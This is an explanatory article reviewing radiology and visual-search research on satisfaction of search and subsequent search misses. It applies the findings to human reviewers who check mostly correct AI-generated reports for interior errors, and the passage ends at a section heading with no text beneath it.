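# Satisfaction of search: do reviewers of mostly correct AI outputs stop looking too early?

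## The reviewer's problem: when to stop looking

Satisfaction of search means that people are less likely to detect a further target once they have found one. The term comes from radiology. In the 1960s researchers noticed that radiologists who had spotted one abnormality in an image were more likely to miss another, and supposed that they felt satisfied and stopped searching too soon. Cognitive scientists later found the same effect among students looking for letters on a screen. They call it a subsequent search miss, a term that doesn't assume a cause, because researchers still dispute what the cause is. *From “satisfaction of search” to “subsequent search misses”* (Adamo, Gereke and colleagues, 2021) reviews both bodies of work.

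People who check the work of AI systems face a similar decision. After confirming the main result of a long answer, or finding a mistake in it, they have to choose whether to keep reading. The choice matters more now because AI outputs have become longer and contain fewer errors. According to *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026), one AI research report may contain hundreds of claims, and verifying a single claim can take hours. In *DealsFlow* (Tang and Carson, 2026), two analysts checked 240 cited claims in 20 AI reports on start-ups. The sources fully supported 84.2% of the claims, but 14 of the 20 reports still needed at least one correction.

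### A report with forty claims

Suppose a hospital committee asks an AI system whether current guidelines support lending wearable heart monitors to patients who may have an irregular heartbeat. The system returns a report with 40 checkable claims. One of them is the main conclusion, that the guidelines do support it, and this is right. Thirty-six of the other claims are right too. Three are wrong:

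- Claim 9 has a heart-rate threshold of 175 beats per minute where the guideline has 170.
- Claim 24 puts a recommendation in the guideline's strongest class, when it belongs one class lower.
- Claim 35 has the wrong closing date for a regulator's investigation of a monitor manufacturer. It cites the regulator's real page, which has the right date.

These are interior errors, meaning errors in a step, claim or detail other than the main conclusion. The hospital is fictional, but the errors are based on real ones. The first two come from *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), in which experts reviewed 100 AI claims that an automatic checker had already accepted. They judged five wrong, all for small deviations like these and none for invented clinical content. The date error is based on one in *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026), where an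 AI-generated financial report gave February 2024 as the closing date of a British competition inquiry into Amazon, but the government page it cited gave 3 November.

Three errors in 40 claims is a rate of 7.5%, higher than the 3.2% the cardiology team estimated for all the claims its checker had accepted. Even at 3.2%, about 73% of 40-claim reports (1 − 0.968⁴⁰) would contain at least one error if errors were independent.

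A reviewer starts with the report's conclusion, because the committee will act on it. She opens the guideline, finds the passage on monitors and sees that the conclusion holds. This is a conclusion check, which verifies the main answer but none of the claims behind it. If she stops here, she will have caught none of the three errors.

Suppose she instead goes back to the top and checks each claim in order against its source. At claim 9 she finds 170 in the guideline but 175 in the report. She could stop here too and send the report back with a note, but she would have caught only one of the three errors.

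Or she carries on, and claims 10 to 21 all hold up. After checking twelve claims over several minutes without finding another error, she closes the document. She has still caught only one error, and the next was three claims further on.

### Three different reasons to stop

The reviewer could have stopped after confirming a conclusion, after finding a first error, or after going a while without finding any. If one of these events makes her stop sooner than she otherwise would have, that is early termination. She has learned something different in each case, so the three should not be treated as the same lapse of diligence.

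Confirming the conclusion is a reason to trust the rest of the report somewhat more, because a system that reached the right answer probably got many of the steps right too. But the check directly tests only one of the 40 claims, and the recommendation can be correct even when the heart-rate threshold behind it is wrong.

A first error is, if anything, a reason to search harder, since a system that garbled one threshold may have garbled others. But the reviewer might stop anyway if she only had to decide whether the report was fit to send on, because she has her answer at claim 9. She also has new work to do, since finding an error starts another round of correcting and rechecking, as the cognitive engineer Karen Feigh points out in *Catching AI's mistakes is a mental burden* (2026, republished by the Kansas Press Association).

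A stretch where the reviewer finds no errors is harder to interpret. If she sees twelve seemingly sound claims in a row, she cannot tell from them whether the rest of the report is clean, the errors lie further on, or she has just missed one. Feigh contrasts checking with writing, where people generally know when they are done. A reviewer does not know whether there is an error, let alone where it is or what it looks like.

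The research covers these occasions very unevenly. Radiology has mostly studied the first find, and still does. Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues (2026) report in *Satisfaction of search* that people who had found one hidden face in a forest scene searched almost four seconds less and found fewer of the harder faces. Work on rare targets, which people miss more often than common ones, is relevant to the quiet stretch. For AI outputs, though, the question is mostly about the confirmed conclusion, because reviewers of a system that usually gets the main answer right will encounter that occasion most often, and probably early.

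The radiology evidence concerns the effect of finding an abnormality, so it is weak evidence that reviewers stop looking after finding an AI's answer correct. In an X-ray, finding the fracture may also settle the diagnosis. The original theory, as Adamo and colleagues describe it, was that radiologists became satisfied with the meaning of the image. *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* (Brunyé, Drew and colleagues, 2019) likewise describes diagnosis as a cycle of forming and testing hypotheses, in which the search may end once the clinician has confirmed one. That is similar to what happens after a reviewer checks an AI report's conclusion. But in an AI report, finding an error and finding the answer correct are separate events, and the first gives the reviewer a reason to distrust the report while the second gives a reason to trust it.

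### Counting what a reviewer catches

Suppose the reviewer does read all 40 claims and reports six of them as wrong. Two of the six are real errors, and the other four are correct claims that she misjudged. Her hit rate, the share of real errors that she reports, is 2 out of 3, or 67%. Her false-alarm rate, the share of correct claims that she reports as wrong, is 4 out of 37, or 11%.

Both numbers depend on her reporting threshold, which is how sure she must be that something is an error before she reports it. Say she is 90% sure that claim 9 is wrong, 60% sure about claim 24, 30% sure about claim 35, and between 50% and 70% sure about each of the four correct claims. If she reports everything above 50%, she makes the six reports just described. If her threshold is 80%, she reports only claim 9. Her hit rate then halves to 33% and her false-alarm rate drops to zero, even though she understands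 the text equally well in both cases.

So a lower hit rate by itself does not show that someone has become worse at spotting errors. Three errors are too few for a proper comparison, so the invented figures below cover ten reports like this one, with a total of 30 errors scattered evenly among 370 correct claims. The hit rate falls from 70% in the first row to 50% in all the others.

| Reviewer | Errors reported, of 30 | Correct claims reported as wrong, of 370 |
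|---|---|---|
| At the start | 21 (70%) | 37 (10%) |
| Detects errors less well | 15 (50%) | 83 (22%) |
| Uses a stricter threshold | 15 (50%) | 13 (4%) |
| Stops after claim 29 of each report | 15 (50%) | 27 (7%) |

The false alarms separate worse detection from a stricter threshold. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, explain why, using signal detection theory, the standard mathematics for decisions under uncertainty. Right and wrong claims each produce a spread of suspicion in the reviewer's mind, and the two spreads overlap. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between their centres. In the simplest version of the theory

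d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

where z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. The reviewer begins with a d′ of about 1.8. When she detects errors less well, the spreads move together and d′ falls to about 0.8, so she misses more errors and also suspects more sound claims. With a stricter threshold d′ stays at 1.8, and she reports less of everything.

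*Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* cites a Norwegian screening programme in which readers recalled slightly fewer women with cancer as they spent longer on the task, while their recalls of healthy women fell by more. One possible explanation is that the readers adopted a stricter threshold for recall.

The last row of the table is easy to misread. A reviewer who stops early also produces fewer hits and fewer false alarms, because a claim she never reads can produce neither. Her totals look much like those of a reviewer who has become more cautious about flagging claims, and only a record of which claims she read would distinguish the two. When false alarms are already close to zero, they have no room to fall, so a stricter threshold becomes indistinguishable from worse detection, as Skinner and Giesbrecht point out. A study of careful reviewers who almost never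 flag a sound claim would have this problem.

### Three ways to miss an error

A reviewer who keeps reading can still miss an error that is right in front of her. The best-known evidence comes from Kundel, Nodine and Carmody, who tracked clinicians' eyes as they searched chest X-rays for lung nodules. According to the review *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception*, about 30% of the misses were search errors, in which the clinician's eyes never landed on the nodule. Another 25% were recognition errors, in which the eyes landed on it only briefly. The remaining 45% were decision errors, in which the clinician looked at it long or repeatedly but still did not report it.

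Radiologists can look at something very large and fail to recognize it. In another experiment from the same review, researchers inserted a picture of a gorilla into a set of lung scans. Of 24 radiologists searching the scans for small, round, white nodules, 20 failed to notice the gorilla, though their eyes had rested on it for about a third of a second on average.

The 30/25/45 split should not be generalised beyond chest X-rays. *What do we know about volumetric medical image interpretation?* describes a virtual fly-through of the colon in which search errors almost disappeared, and a lung-scan study with relatively few decision errors. The line between recognition and decision errors is also rough. The original researchers drew it at 600 milliseconds of gaze, but Brunyé and colleagues object that a viewer may look at something for a long time because they are struggling to make sense of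 it, without having recognised it.

The distinction itself carries over to text, except that reading a sentence is often not enough to count as looking at the error. A reader can't tell that "175 beats per minute" is wrong without checking the guideline. Three reviewers could miss claim 9 in different ways. The first stops before reaching it, or reads it without opening the guideline. The second opens the guideline and reads both numbers but doesn't notice that they differ. The third notices the difference but decides that five beats are not worth mentioning.

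Telling all three to be more careful would be a poor remedy. The reviewer who never looked needs a way to cover more of the output, perhaps a checklist of claims or a colleague who starts from the other end. Experts don't always need to check everything, because they learn where not to look. One study of lung scans found that radiologists searched on average 26% of the lung tissue but covered 75% of the nodules. They can do this because they know where nodules tend to be. A reviewer of AI text has fewer clues about where the errors are, since a wrong date in claim 35 reads just like the correct dates around it.

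Checking more of the output does not help a reviewer who looked at an error without recognising it. She needs the relevant passage next to the claim, or better knowledge of the subject and of the mistakes such systems make. Expertise alone may not be enough. Huang and colleagues asked PhD-level specialists to judge claims from AI reports in their own fields. They hid claims with known answers among the others, and four in five of these contained a planted error. The specialists judged 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly. Skipping claims probably does not explain their mistakes, because the task required a verdict on each one. Their accuracy rose to 90.9% over four rounds in which they judged evidence that AI checkers gave them, though some of that gain may come from seeing the same claims again.

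The reviewer who noticed the five beats and let them go needs to know what counts as an error; more time or better sources wouldn't help her. If she had been told to report every number that differs from its source, however slightly, she would have flagged claim 9. She might also have flagged it if she'd had a box marked "minor" to tick. Either change lowers her reporting threshold, so she will also flag more claims that turn out to be fine, and someone will have to spend time clearing them.

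## Finding one abnormality and missing the next: the evidence from radiology

A seven-year-old boy fell and hurt his elbow. The radiologist found two subtle fractures on his X-rays but missed a dislocation at the end of one forearm bone. *Perceptual errors in pediatric radiology* (Taylor, 2017) presents the case as an example of satisfaction of search.

The idea that satisfied radiologists stop looking goes back to Tuddenham in 1962 and Smith in 1967, but nobody tested it for almost thirty years. Such misses may account for up to a third of some types of reading error, according to a 2021 review by Adamo and colleagues. But counting them can't show that finding the first abnormality caused the radiologist to miss the next. The dislocation in the boy's elbow may have been hard to see on those images, and the same radiologist might have missed it even if the boy had no fractures. Testing this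 would require showing radiologists the same elbow without the fractures.

### The same film with and without a nodule

In *Satisfaction of Search in Diagnostic Radiology*, Berbaum, Franken and colleagues (1990) took chest films with a real abnormality, the "native" lesion, and made a copy of each with a simulated nodule elsewhere in the image. They chose nodules because few other abnormalities could be simulated convincingly on an X-ray. They then compared how accurately readers detected the native lesion with and without the nodule, ignoring anything readers reported about the nodule.

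The native lesion is identical in both versions of the film, so if readers do worse at finding it when there is a nodule, the nodule must be the reason. This rules out the most obvious alternative explanation, that lesions on films with two abnormalities happen to be harder to see. The same method would work for the hospital's AI report on heart monitors. One group of reviewers would get the report as it stands, and another would get a copy with the heart-rate threshold in claim 9 corrected. The researchers would then compare how often each group caught the misclassified recommendation in claim 24.

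Berbaum and colleagues also had to separate worse detection from greater caution. They used a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots a reader's hit rate against the false-alarm rate at every reporting threshold, from reporting only the surest findings to reporting every vague suspicion. The area under the curve is 1 for a reader who rates every abnormal film as more suspicious than every normal one, and 0.5 for a reader who is guessing. A reader who only becomes more cautious moves along the same curve, so the area doesn't change.

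Adding the nodules reduced both the average area (p = 0.025) and a second measure of accuracy (p = 0.017). The evidence was weaker when the researchers pooled all the readers' ratings into one curve (p = 0.080 and 0.047). They called the effect substantial, but these results are only moderately strong evidence for it. *Does Computer-Aided Diagnosis for Lung Tumors Change Satisfaction of Search*, a later chest experiment, gives some idea of the effect's size. The area fell from 0.68 to 0.65 when the images had added nodules, which software had marked for the readers.

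A drawback of the 1990 design is that it measures the effect of a nodule being present, regardless of whether the reader found it or found it first. A nodule she overlooks can't cause satisfaction of search, so including those films probably makes the average effect look smaller than the effect of finding a nodule.

### Failing to see it or hesitating to report it

After digital images had replaced film, Berbaum, Krupinski and colleagues (2015) repeated the experiment in *Satisfaction of Search in Chest Radiography 2015*. Twenty radiologists read 64 chest X-rays twice, once with an added nodule and once without. Half of the images had some other abnormality, such as pneumonia or a broken rib.

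This time the nodules made no difference to accuracy (p = 0.93), but they made the radiologists less willing to report other abnormalities (p < 0.001). Counting every report, however tentative, the radiologists caught 46.7% of the other abnormalities when there was no nodule and 39.5% when there was one. False alarms also fell, from 17.4% to 11.6%. Putting these averages into the formula for d′ gives about 0.9 with or without the nodule, so the lower hit rate, which on its own would look like the classic effect, points to a stricter reporting threshold. The radiologists also spent just as long on the images.

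Researchers now distinguish two types of satisfaction of search. In Type I, the hit rate falls and the false-alarm rate stays the same, which means readers have become worse at detecting the abnormality. In Type II, both rates fall because readers have become more reluctant to report abnormalities.

The early film studies had more mixed results than the 2021 review by Adamo and colleagues suggests. The review describes them as mostly Type I and the later digital studies as more often Type II. When Berbaum and colleagues reanalysed their older experiments for the 2015 paper, they found a real loss of accuracy, but also a shift in reporting threshold that they had overlooked the first time. With a nodule present, readers' hit rate fell from 59.7% to 51.9% and their false-alarm rate from 32.8% to 24.7%. In their most confident reports, however, readers had fewer hits but no fewer false alarms,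 which is the Type I pattern.

Nobody knows why the loss of accuracy disappeared. Berbaum and colleagues suggest that changes in radiologists' training and practice may be part of the reason.

### Minor and major injuries

In accident victims, the second injury is often on a different image from the first. In *Missed fractures resulting from satisfaction of search effect*, Berbaum, El-Khoury and colleagues (1994) combined X-rays from real patients to create 65 simulated patients, 46 of whom had a subtle test fracture. Each case had two versions, one in which no other X-ray showed a fracture and one in which the researchers substituted an X-ray that did. Readers detected the test fracture less accurately in cases where they had reported the other one, so the effect doesn't depend on both abnormalities being in the same image.

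If radiologists miss abnormalities because finding one satisfies them, they should miss the most after finding a life-threatening injury. *Satisfaction of Search in Multitrauma Patients* (Berbaum, El-Khoury and colleagues, 2007) tested this with 70 simulated patients. One had a subtle fracture in a small bone of the foot. The researchers added a fractured hip socket in the first experiment and replaced it with dislocated neck vertebrae in the second.

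The minor injuries made 12 radiology readers substantially worse at detecting the subtle fractures (p < 0.01). The major injuries had no such effect on 12 other radiology readers, nor on 17 orthopaedic readers in a third experiment.

Most of the major injuries were on CT scans, and the subtle fractures were on ordinary X-rays. Readers may have treated the two kinds of image as separate tasks. In *Satisfaction of search for subtle skeletal fractures* (2012), Berbaum, Schartz and colleagues therefore put the major injuries on X-rays too, and tested 24 readers. They still found no drop in accuracy.

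A small experiment from 2001 had suggested the opposite, as readers missed more after major injuries than after minor ones. But it used only ten cases, and just one had no test fracture, so the researchers couldn't estimate false alarms properly. The later experiments are better evidence, although each had only a dozen or two readers and could have missed a small effect. They make it hard to argue that radiologists miss the next injury because the first was so important.

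### Why the second target is usually the harder one

Taylor reports that in a study of bone X-rays with several findings (Ashman, Yu and Wolfman, 2000), readers detected the first finding about 78% of the time, but the second and third only about 40% of the time. The study had no matched images with the first finding removed.

Without them, the gap is hard to interpret. If the "first" finding is whichever one the reader reported first, a gap of this size could appear even if spotting one abnormality had no effect on spotting the other. Suppose an X-ray shows two equally visible fractures, and a reader has a 55% chance of spotting each one, regardless of whether she spots the other. She will find at least one on about 80% of such X-rays (1 − 0.45²), but both on only about 30% (0.55²).

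A similar problem affected laboratory experiments with letters on a screen. Psychologists compared how often people found a lone target with how often they found a second target after a first. But people looking for two targets tend to find the easier one first, so the one left over is harder, on average, than a lone target, which makes the comparison unfair.

*How to correctly put the “subsequent” in subsequent search miss errors* (Adamo, Cox and colleagues, 2019) demonstrated this with 60 students who searched for Ts among Ls. For every display with two Ts, the researchers made two more, each with a different T replaced by an L. The Ts that students found first in a pair were also the ones they found faster and more often when each T appeared alone. When the researchers compared each second T only with the same T on its own, the effect became somewhat smaller but did not disappear.

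Matching the displays in this way only deals with difficulty that comes from the layout. A student might also overlook a T because her attention lapsed for a moment, and find it at once if she saw the same display again. Becker, Anderson and Brascamp (2020), in *A novel, unbiased approach to evaluating subsequent search misses*, therefore left the bias in and calculated how often people would seem to find the second target if finding the first made no difference.

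Call the target of interest A and the other one B. Let p be the hit rate for A. Let r be the share of displays on which people found A second, out of all those on which they found both. If finding B has no effect on finding A, the expected hit rate for A after B is

pr / (pr + 1 − p).

The original formula includes the hit rate for B as well, but it cancels out.

For example, suppose 100 X-rays each show a fracture (A) and a nodule (B). Readers find the fracture on 50 and the nodule on 80, and finding one has no effect on finding the other. They will then find both on 40 X-rays and only the nodule on another 40. Suppose also that they find the fracture second on 30 of the 40 X-rays where they find both.

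The usual calculation leaves out the ten X-rays on which they found the fracture first. It divides 30 by the 70 on which they found the nodule first or found only the nodule, which gives 43%. The hit rate for the fracture seems to have dropped by seven percentage points, even though the nodule had no effect on it. The formula gives the same result, since 0.5 × 0.75 / (0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5) = 0.43. Only a hit rate below 43% would be evidence of a real effect.

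The bias grows when A is harder to find or when people find it first more often. If the readers had found the fracture first on half of the 40 X-rays, the expected hit rate would have been only 33%.

Becker and colleagues applied the correction to two of their own experiments, with 26 and 33 students. The usual calculation had shown a significant effect in both, but the effect disappeared after the correction. The data were at least 4.5 times as likely if there was no effect as if there was one.

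In the letter searches from the 2019 study, however, an effect remained. Thirty students searched displays with a dark T, a faint T or both. The table, using figures Adamo and colleagues compiled for their 2021 review, shows four ways of calculating how much less often the students found the faint T when they had also found a dark one. Cohen's d is the average drop divided by its standard deviation across students, and researchers conventionally call anything above 0.8 large.

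| Displays with two Ts that count | Compared with | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|
| All those where students found the dark T | All faint Ts shown alone | 0.93 |
| Those where they found the dark T first | All faint Ts shown alone | 1.63 |
| Those where they found the dark T first | The same faint Ts shown alone | 1.50 |
| Those where they found the dark T first | The hit rate expected from the formula | 0.95 |

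So the same clicks by the same students can yield an effect of 0.93 or 1.63, depending on the calculation. The oldest calculation (first row) gives a result close to the newest (last row). This makes sense because the first row includes the displays on which students found the faint T before the dark one, and the formula corrects for leaving them out.

The correction could also be too strong. It assumes that, without a real effect, whether a person finds one target is unrelated to whether they find the other. But a student whose attention drifts will tend to miss both Ts on one display and find both on the next. Finding one T will then seem to help with finding the other, which can hide part of a real effect.

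A simpler check is to compare the hit rate for A alone with its hit rate when B is also present, whatever the order. Becker and colleagues recommend this as a first step, and it gives a d of 0.79 for the same students. Berbaum and colleagues made essentially the same comparison with their chest films in 1990. Their design could not show the effect of finding the nodule, but for the same reason it was not subject to this bias.

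### A large drop in virtual mammograms

The bias does matter for a more recent medical experiment. In *Assessing satisfaction of search in virtual mammograms for experienced and novice searchers*, Adamo, Roque and colleagues (2023) generated breast images by computer and inserted up to two lesions in each. As in the letter experiment, every image with two lesions had two matching copies, each with one lesion removed.

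The participants were 34 people with experience of reading breast images, most of them radiologists or trainees, and 42 undergraduates with none. On average, they found 52.2% of the lesions that appeared alone, but only 29.6% of the lesions that remained after they had found one. The experienced readers did no better than the undergraduates on either measure, and their hit rate dropped just as much.

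Some of that 22.6-point drop may come from the order in which people find things. If readers had an independent 52.2% chance of finding each of two lesions, those who found at least one would find both only about 35% of the time. The matched images remove any part of this bias that comes from the images, but not the part that comes from readers' lapses. On these figures, the real effect could be from about 6 to 23 points.

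The task was also unlike real screening. Readers couldn't zoom in or adjust the contrast, and 45 of the 52 images had at least one lesion. Both groups had false alarm rates above 50% on images with a single lesion.

The instructions may also have contributed to the drop. Readers knew that an image had at most two lesions, so many may have allowed themselves two clicks. That would give them two tries at a lone lesion, but only one try at a second lesion after they had found the first. Consistent with this, false-alarm rates were lower on the images with two lesions, at 34% for the experienced readers and 41% for the undergraduates. But a Type II effect would also lower them, if finding one lesion made readers more cautious about reporting another.

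## Why the second target is missed: early stopping and its rivals

Early termination was the first explanation for satisfaction of search, and researchers have since proposed two rivals. Finding the first target may bias people towards others that look like it, or it may use up attention and memory they need to find the next one. More recently, researchers have tried to unite all three explanations in one theory.

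The explanation matters to anyone checking an AI report, because telling a reviewer to read further will help only if she stopped too early.

### Radiologists who kept looking

If finding one abnormality makes radiologists stop early, they should spend less time on an image that contains an extra abnormality. In *Time Course of Satisfaction of Search*, Berbaum, Franken and colleagues (1991) timed ten readers as they searched chest X-rays with and without a simulated nodule. Adding the nodule made the readers less accurate at detecting other abnormalities but did not shorten their search. In a typical inspection of 46 seconds, they found the nodule after 18 seconds and the other abnormality after 25, then kept searching for about 20 more.

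Radiologists had usually looked at the abnormalities they missed. In *Role of faulty visual search in the satisfaction of search effect* (1998), Berbaum, Franken and colleagues tracked the eyes of 20 radiologists reading ten chest X-rays, nine of which had a real abnormality. The radiologists looked at the abnormalities they missed for an average of 7.8 seconds when the image also had a nodule and 7.5 seconds when it did not. In a 1995 experiment described in a 2021 review by Adamo and colleagues, radiologists' eyes landed on about 90% of the abnormalities they missed.

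Wolfe (2016), in *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, wrote that Berbaum had shown the early-stopping explanation to be incorrect, but also cited evidence that people sometimes do stop searching too soon.

However, total search time is a poor test of early stopping. As Hollingworth and colleagues point out, it includes the time a reader spends examining and reporting the first abnormality. If she spends ten seconds on a nodule and ten seconds less on the rest of the image, the total stays the same.

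Something similar happened with CT scans. A CT scan is a stack of images, or slices, through the body, so researchers can time the slices with a nodule separately from the others. Caldwell, Ellingson and colleagues (2013), in *Satisfaction of Search from Detection of Pulmonary Nodules in Computed Tomography*, did this in two experiments with a total of 32 residents and fellows, doctors still training in radiology or one of its specialties. When a scan had added nodules, readers spent 9 seconds longer on the slices that contained them and 12 seconds less on the rest, so their total time hardly changed.

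The readers in the CT study missed more of the other abnormalities but also made fewer false reports. Caldwell and colleagues concluded that the readers had adopted a stricter reporting threshold, as radiologists reading chest X-rays did in 2015. Early stopping would also reduce correct and false reports alike. Both causes probably played a part, but we can't tell from the totals how much each contributed.

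The type of image may explain why the chest X-ray and CT studies disagree. A chest X-ray is a single picture, and 46 seconds is long enough to look at most of it. A CT scan has far more to look at, so hurrying probably causes more misses. According to the 2021 review, when people searched screens of scattered letters, where a target can be anywhere, they never looked at about half of the second targets they missed. However, they rarely stopped searching right after finding the first target.

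In letter searches, people who spent less time looking after their first find were more likely to miss the second target, even after researchers controlled for each person's sustained attention, measured on a separate task. In *"Satisfaction" in search* (2019), Stothart and Brockmole sometimes interrupted people after a first find to ask whether they expected another. Those who expected one generally searched longer, and they were less likely to miss it.

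### Faces hidden in a forest

The strongest evidence for early stopping comes from experiments that Hollingworth and colleagues published in August 2026. They wanted a task that anyone could do but that resembled reading an X-ray, where a target blends into its surroundings and the reader can't be sure she has looked everywhere. They hid semi-transparent faces in photographs of forests and jungles, and told 60 people recruited online that each scene would contain zero, one or two faces. A program compared each face with the background and put some where they would be fairly obvious and others where they would be faint.

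Thirty-six of the 60 scenes came in three versions, with an obvious face, a faint face or both. Each participant saw only one version of a scene. The other 24 scenes had either one obvious face or none. When participants spotted a face, they clicked on it, rated how sure they were, and said whether it looked happy or angry. Then they resumed searching until they decided they had found everything. The researchers subtracted the time spent on these reports, which avoids the problem with the 1991 study.

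They also gave a shorter version to 18 radiologists at a conference in Vienna.

| | 60 online participants | 18 radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Found the faint face when it was alone | 58.3% | 68.5% |
| Found the faint face beside an obvious one | 48.1% | 50.0% |
| Search time when they missed a lone faint face | 16.5 s | 31.9 s |
| Search time when they found only the obvious face of two | 12.8 s | about 17.5 s |

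Participants found the obvious faces about 95% of the time. After finding one, they searched for less time in total than when they had found nothing, and they missed more of the faint faces. For the online participants, this gap remained under a version of Becker and colleagues' correction for the order in which people find targets.

The radiologists' results are less certain because the study had fewer than half as many radiologists as the researchers wanted, and each saw only six scenes of each relevant kind. The last figure in their column is an estimate, because a programming error kept the software from recording how long they spent on their reports. The radiologists also used most of their 30 seconds per scene, while the online participants had time to spare, which may be why the gap looks larger for radiologists.

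A stricter reporting threshold is unlikely to be the main cause. False alarms fell slightly, from 4.6% of scenes with one face to 3.2% of scenes with two. But if people had reported only the faces they were surest of, their average confidence in the faint faces they reported should have risen. That average went from 3.35 to 3.47 on a five-point scale, a difference small enough to be chance.

Hollingworth and colleagues then asked whether the online participants who stopped soonest also missed the most. They measured how long each person kept searching after finding an obvious face in scenes with no second face. Each person's average fell between 2.4 and 21.2 seconds. People who searched longer found more of the faint faces in two-face scenes (r = 0.54), but that could be because patient people find more of everything.

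A second correlation deals with part of this objection. For each person, the researchers took the hit rate for lone faint faces and subtracted the hit rate for faint faces beside an obvious one. This gap tended to be smaller among people who kept searching for longer (r = −0.32). Search time therefore accounts for about 10% of the variation in the gap (r² ≈ 0.10). The true share could be higher, because each person's gap is a noisy measure based on only 12 scenes of each kind. But the researchers did not make anyone search for longer, so they can't be sure that doing so would have closed the gap.

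### Was it a mistake to stop sooner?

Hollingworth and colleagues call this premature termination, which implies that the participants should have kept searching. Whether they should have depends on how likely they were to find another face. The paper's description of the scenes gives the following counts for each online participant.

| | Obvious face present | No obvious face |
|---|---|---|
| Faint face present | 12 scenes | 12 scenes |
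| No faint face | 24 scenes | 12 scenes |

A faint face was present in a third of scenes with an obvious face, but in half of scenes without one. The radiologists' version had the same proportions. A faint face was therefore less likely when there was an obvious one, so it was at least partly reasonable to search for less time after finding the obvious face.

Nobody told the participants about these proportions, and they got no feedback after the practice scenes, but they could have learned the pattern from the faces they found. The averages in the paper imply that people who found an obvious face first then found a faint one only about 15% of the time. In scenes with no obvious face, they found a faint one 29% of the time.

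By the same averages, the scenes that participants left sooner, those where they had found only the obvious face, were less likely to still hide a face. A typical participant found only the obvious face in 5.8 of the two-face scenes and in 22.2 of the scenes where it was the only one. When she stopped searching after finding only the obvious face, the chance that a faint one remained was therefore 5.8 / (5.8 + 22.2), or 21%. In the scenes without an obvious face, she found nothing in the 12 empty ones and missed the faint face in five others, so the chance was 5 / (5 + 12), or 29%.

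This means that a shorter search after a find is not, by itself, evidence of a lapse. It doesn't prove that she stopped at the best moment, though. She had spent less time on those scenes, so the faces still in them may have been easier to find with a few more seconds of searching.

It is also only short compared with the search in which she found nothing, and people can easily change how long they are willing to spend on such a search. In *Great expectations*, Cox, Kravitz and Mitroff (2021) had 84 students look for Ts among Ls on displays that always had one or two Ts. They told one group to expect one or two, and the other to expect zero, one or two. When students missed a lone faint T, those who thought there might be none gave up after 9.4 seconds on average, and the others after 13.7. Those who thought there might be none also found fewer of the lone faint Ts, 70% compared with 83%.

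Once they had found a T, the two groups behaved alike. Both ended their searches of one-T displays after about nine seconds and found 65% of the faint Ts that appeared with a dark one. But one group found more of the faint Ts that appeared alone, so its detection rate fell by about 18 percentage points when a dark T was also present, compared with about 5 in the other group. An apparent satisfaction-of-search effect can therefore grow just because people try harder when they have found nothing.

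Other experiments also suggest that people decide when to stop based on what they expect to find. Fleck, Samei and Mitroff (2010) ran ten experiments with untrained searchers. The effect depended on how common each type of target was, how many targets people expected, and whether time limits or rewards put them under pressure. In *A Bayesian Optimal Foraging Model of Human Visual Search* (2012), Cain, Vul and colleagues varied how many targets their displays usually contained. People searched for longer when they expected more targets and revised their expectations as they searched, but they did not adjust as well as an ideal searcher would have.

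Wolfe compares this to picking blueberries. A picker who wants the most berries in an afternoon should leave a bush once it yields fewer per minute than the average for the field, even if berries remain. A radiologist who followed the same rule might move on from a scan before finding a tumour. Stopping early can therefore be a good use of the searcher's time but still fail the person who relies on the search.

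### Looking for more of the same

The second explanation is perceptual set, a bias towards targets that resemble the one a person has just found. It predicts that people who have found one target will mostly miss others that look different.

The best evidence comes from a simulated baggage check, described in the 2021 review by Adamo and colleagues, with almost 100 kinds of forbidden item. After finding one item, people were less likely to miss a second if it had the same colour or belonged to the same category, such as a gun and bullets. They did best when the two items were identical. But even then they missed the second item more often than when it appeared alone, so a bias towards similar targets can't be the whole explanation.

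The 2007 accident experiments also fit this theory poorly. Radiologists did worse at detecting subtle fractures after finding a minor injury, but not after finding a major one. If finding an injury had primed them to look for others of similar severity, minor injuries should have impaired their performance less than major ones.

Experience may weaken the bias. In Adamo and colleagues' 2023 study, the lesions in the virtual mammograms were either masses or calcifications (small calcium deposits). Undergraduates found 36.7% of second lesions that were the same type as the first, but only 18.9% of those that were the other type. People with experience of reading breast images found about 29% in both cases. They may have known that masses and calcifications can occur together, and so switched more readily from looking for one to looking for the other.

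Difficulty might explain part of the undergraduates' result, without any bias towards similar lesions. In an image with one lesion of each type, the second lesion will tend to be of the harder type, but in an image with two masses it is another mass.

### Attention and memory used up by the first find

According to the third explanation, resource depletion, people keep looking but have less attention or working memory to look with, because some of it is still taken up by the first target. (Working memory holds the few things a person is keeping in mind at any moment.)

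Some experiments in the 2021 review support this. When researchers removed the first target from the screen as soon as people found it, people missed fewer second targets. In another experiment, researchers ended the search at the first find and later showed the same display without the first target. People then found the remaining target as often as if it had always been alone. This second result also fits early stopping, since people starting a new search have to decide again when to end it.

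Crowding other items around a lone target did not make people miss it more often, but crowding them around a second target did. This more specifically supports the idea that people can normally cope with clutter but have less attention to spare after finding the first target.

Adamo, Cain and Mitroff proposed one way this could happen in *Self-Induced Attentional Blink* (2013). In experiments where items flash up one after another in the same place, people often miss a second target that appears 200 to 500 milliseconds after the first, as though they were still busy with the first. This is called the attentional blink. Adamo, Cain and Mitroff found that people searching a still display at their own pace were similarly more likely to miss the second T if their eyes landed on it within about half a second of landing on the first.

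An attentional blink can explain a miss only when the eyes move almost directly from one target to the next. It can hardly explain the results from the forest scenes, where online participants took 3.8 seconds on average to report an obvious face before they resumed searching.

If people miss second targets because they run short of working memory, filling it with something else should make them miss more. *The Role of Working Memory in Dual-Target Visual Search* (Gorbunova, Kozlov and colleagues, 2019) reports three experiments that tested this. In the first, 30 students memorised the colours of four squares and then searched a screen of 20 rectangles for those with a gap on a particular side. After finding an obvious target, they found the faint one 49.6% of the time without the memory task and 49.2% of the time with it.

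The extra load made no difference to the search in the other two experiments either. But when both tasks involved shapes, the students remembered less after searching for two targets than after searching for one. So the targets they had found probably took up some memory, even though having less memory free did not make them miss more. They may have protected the search at the expense of the memory task. If they did not, attention is a better candidate than memory for the scarce resource.

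### One theory for all three

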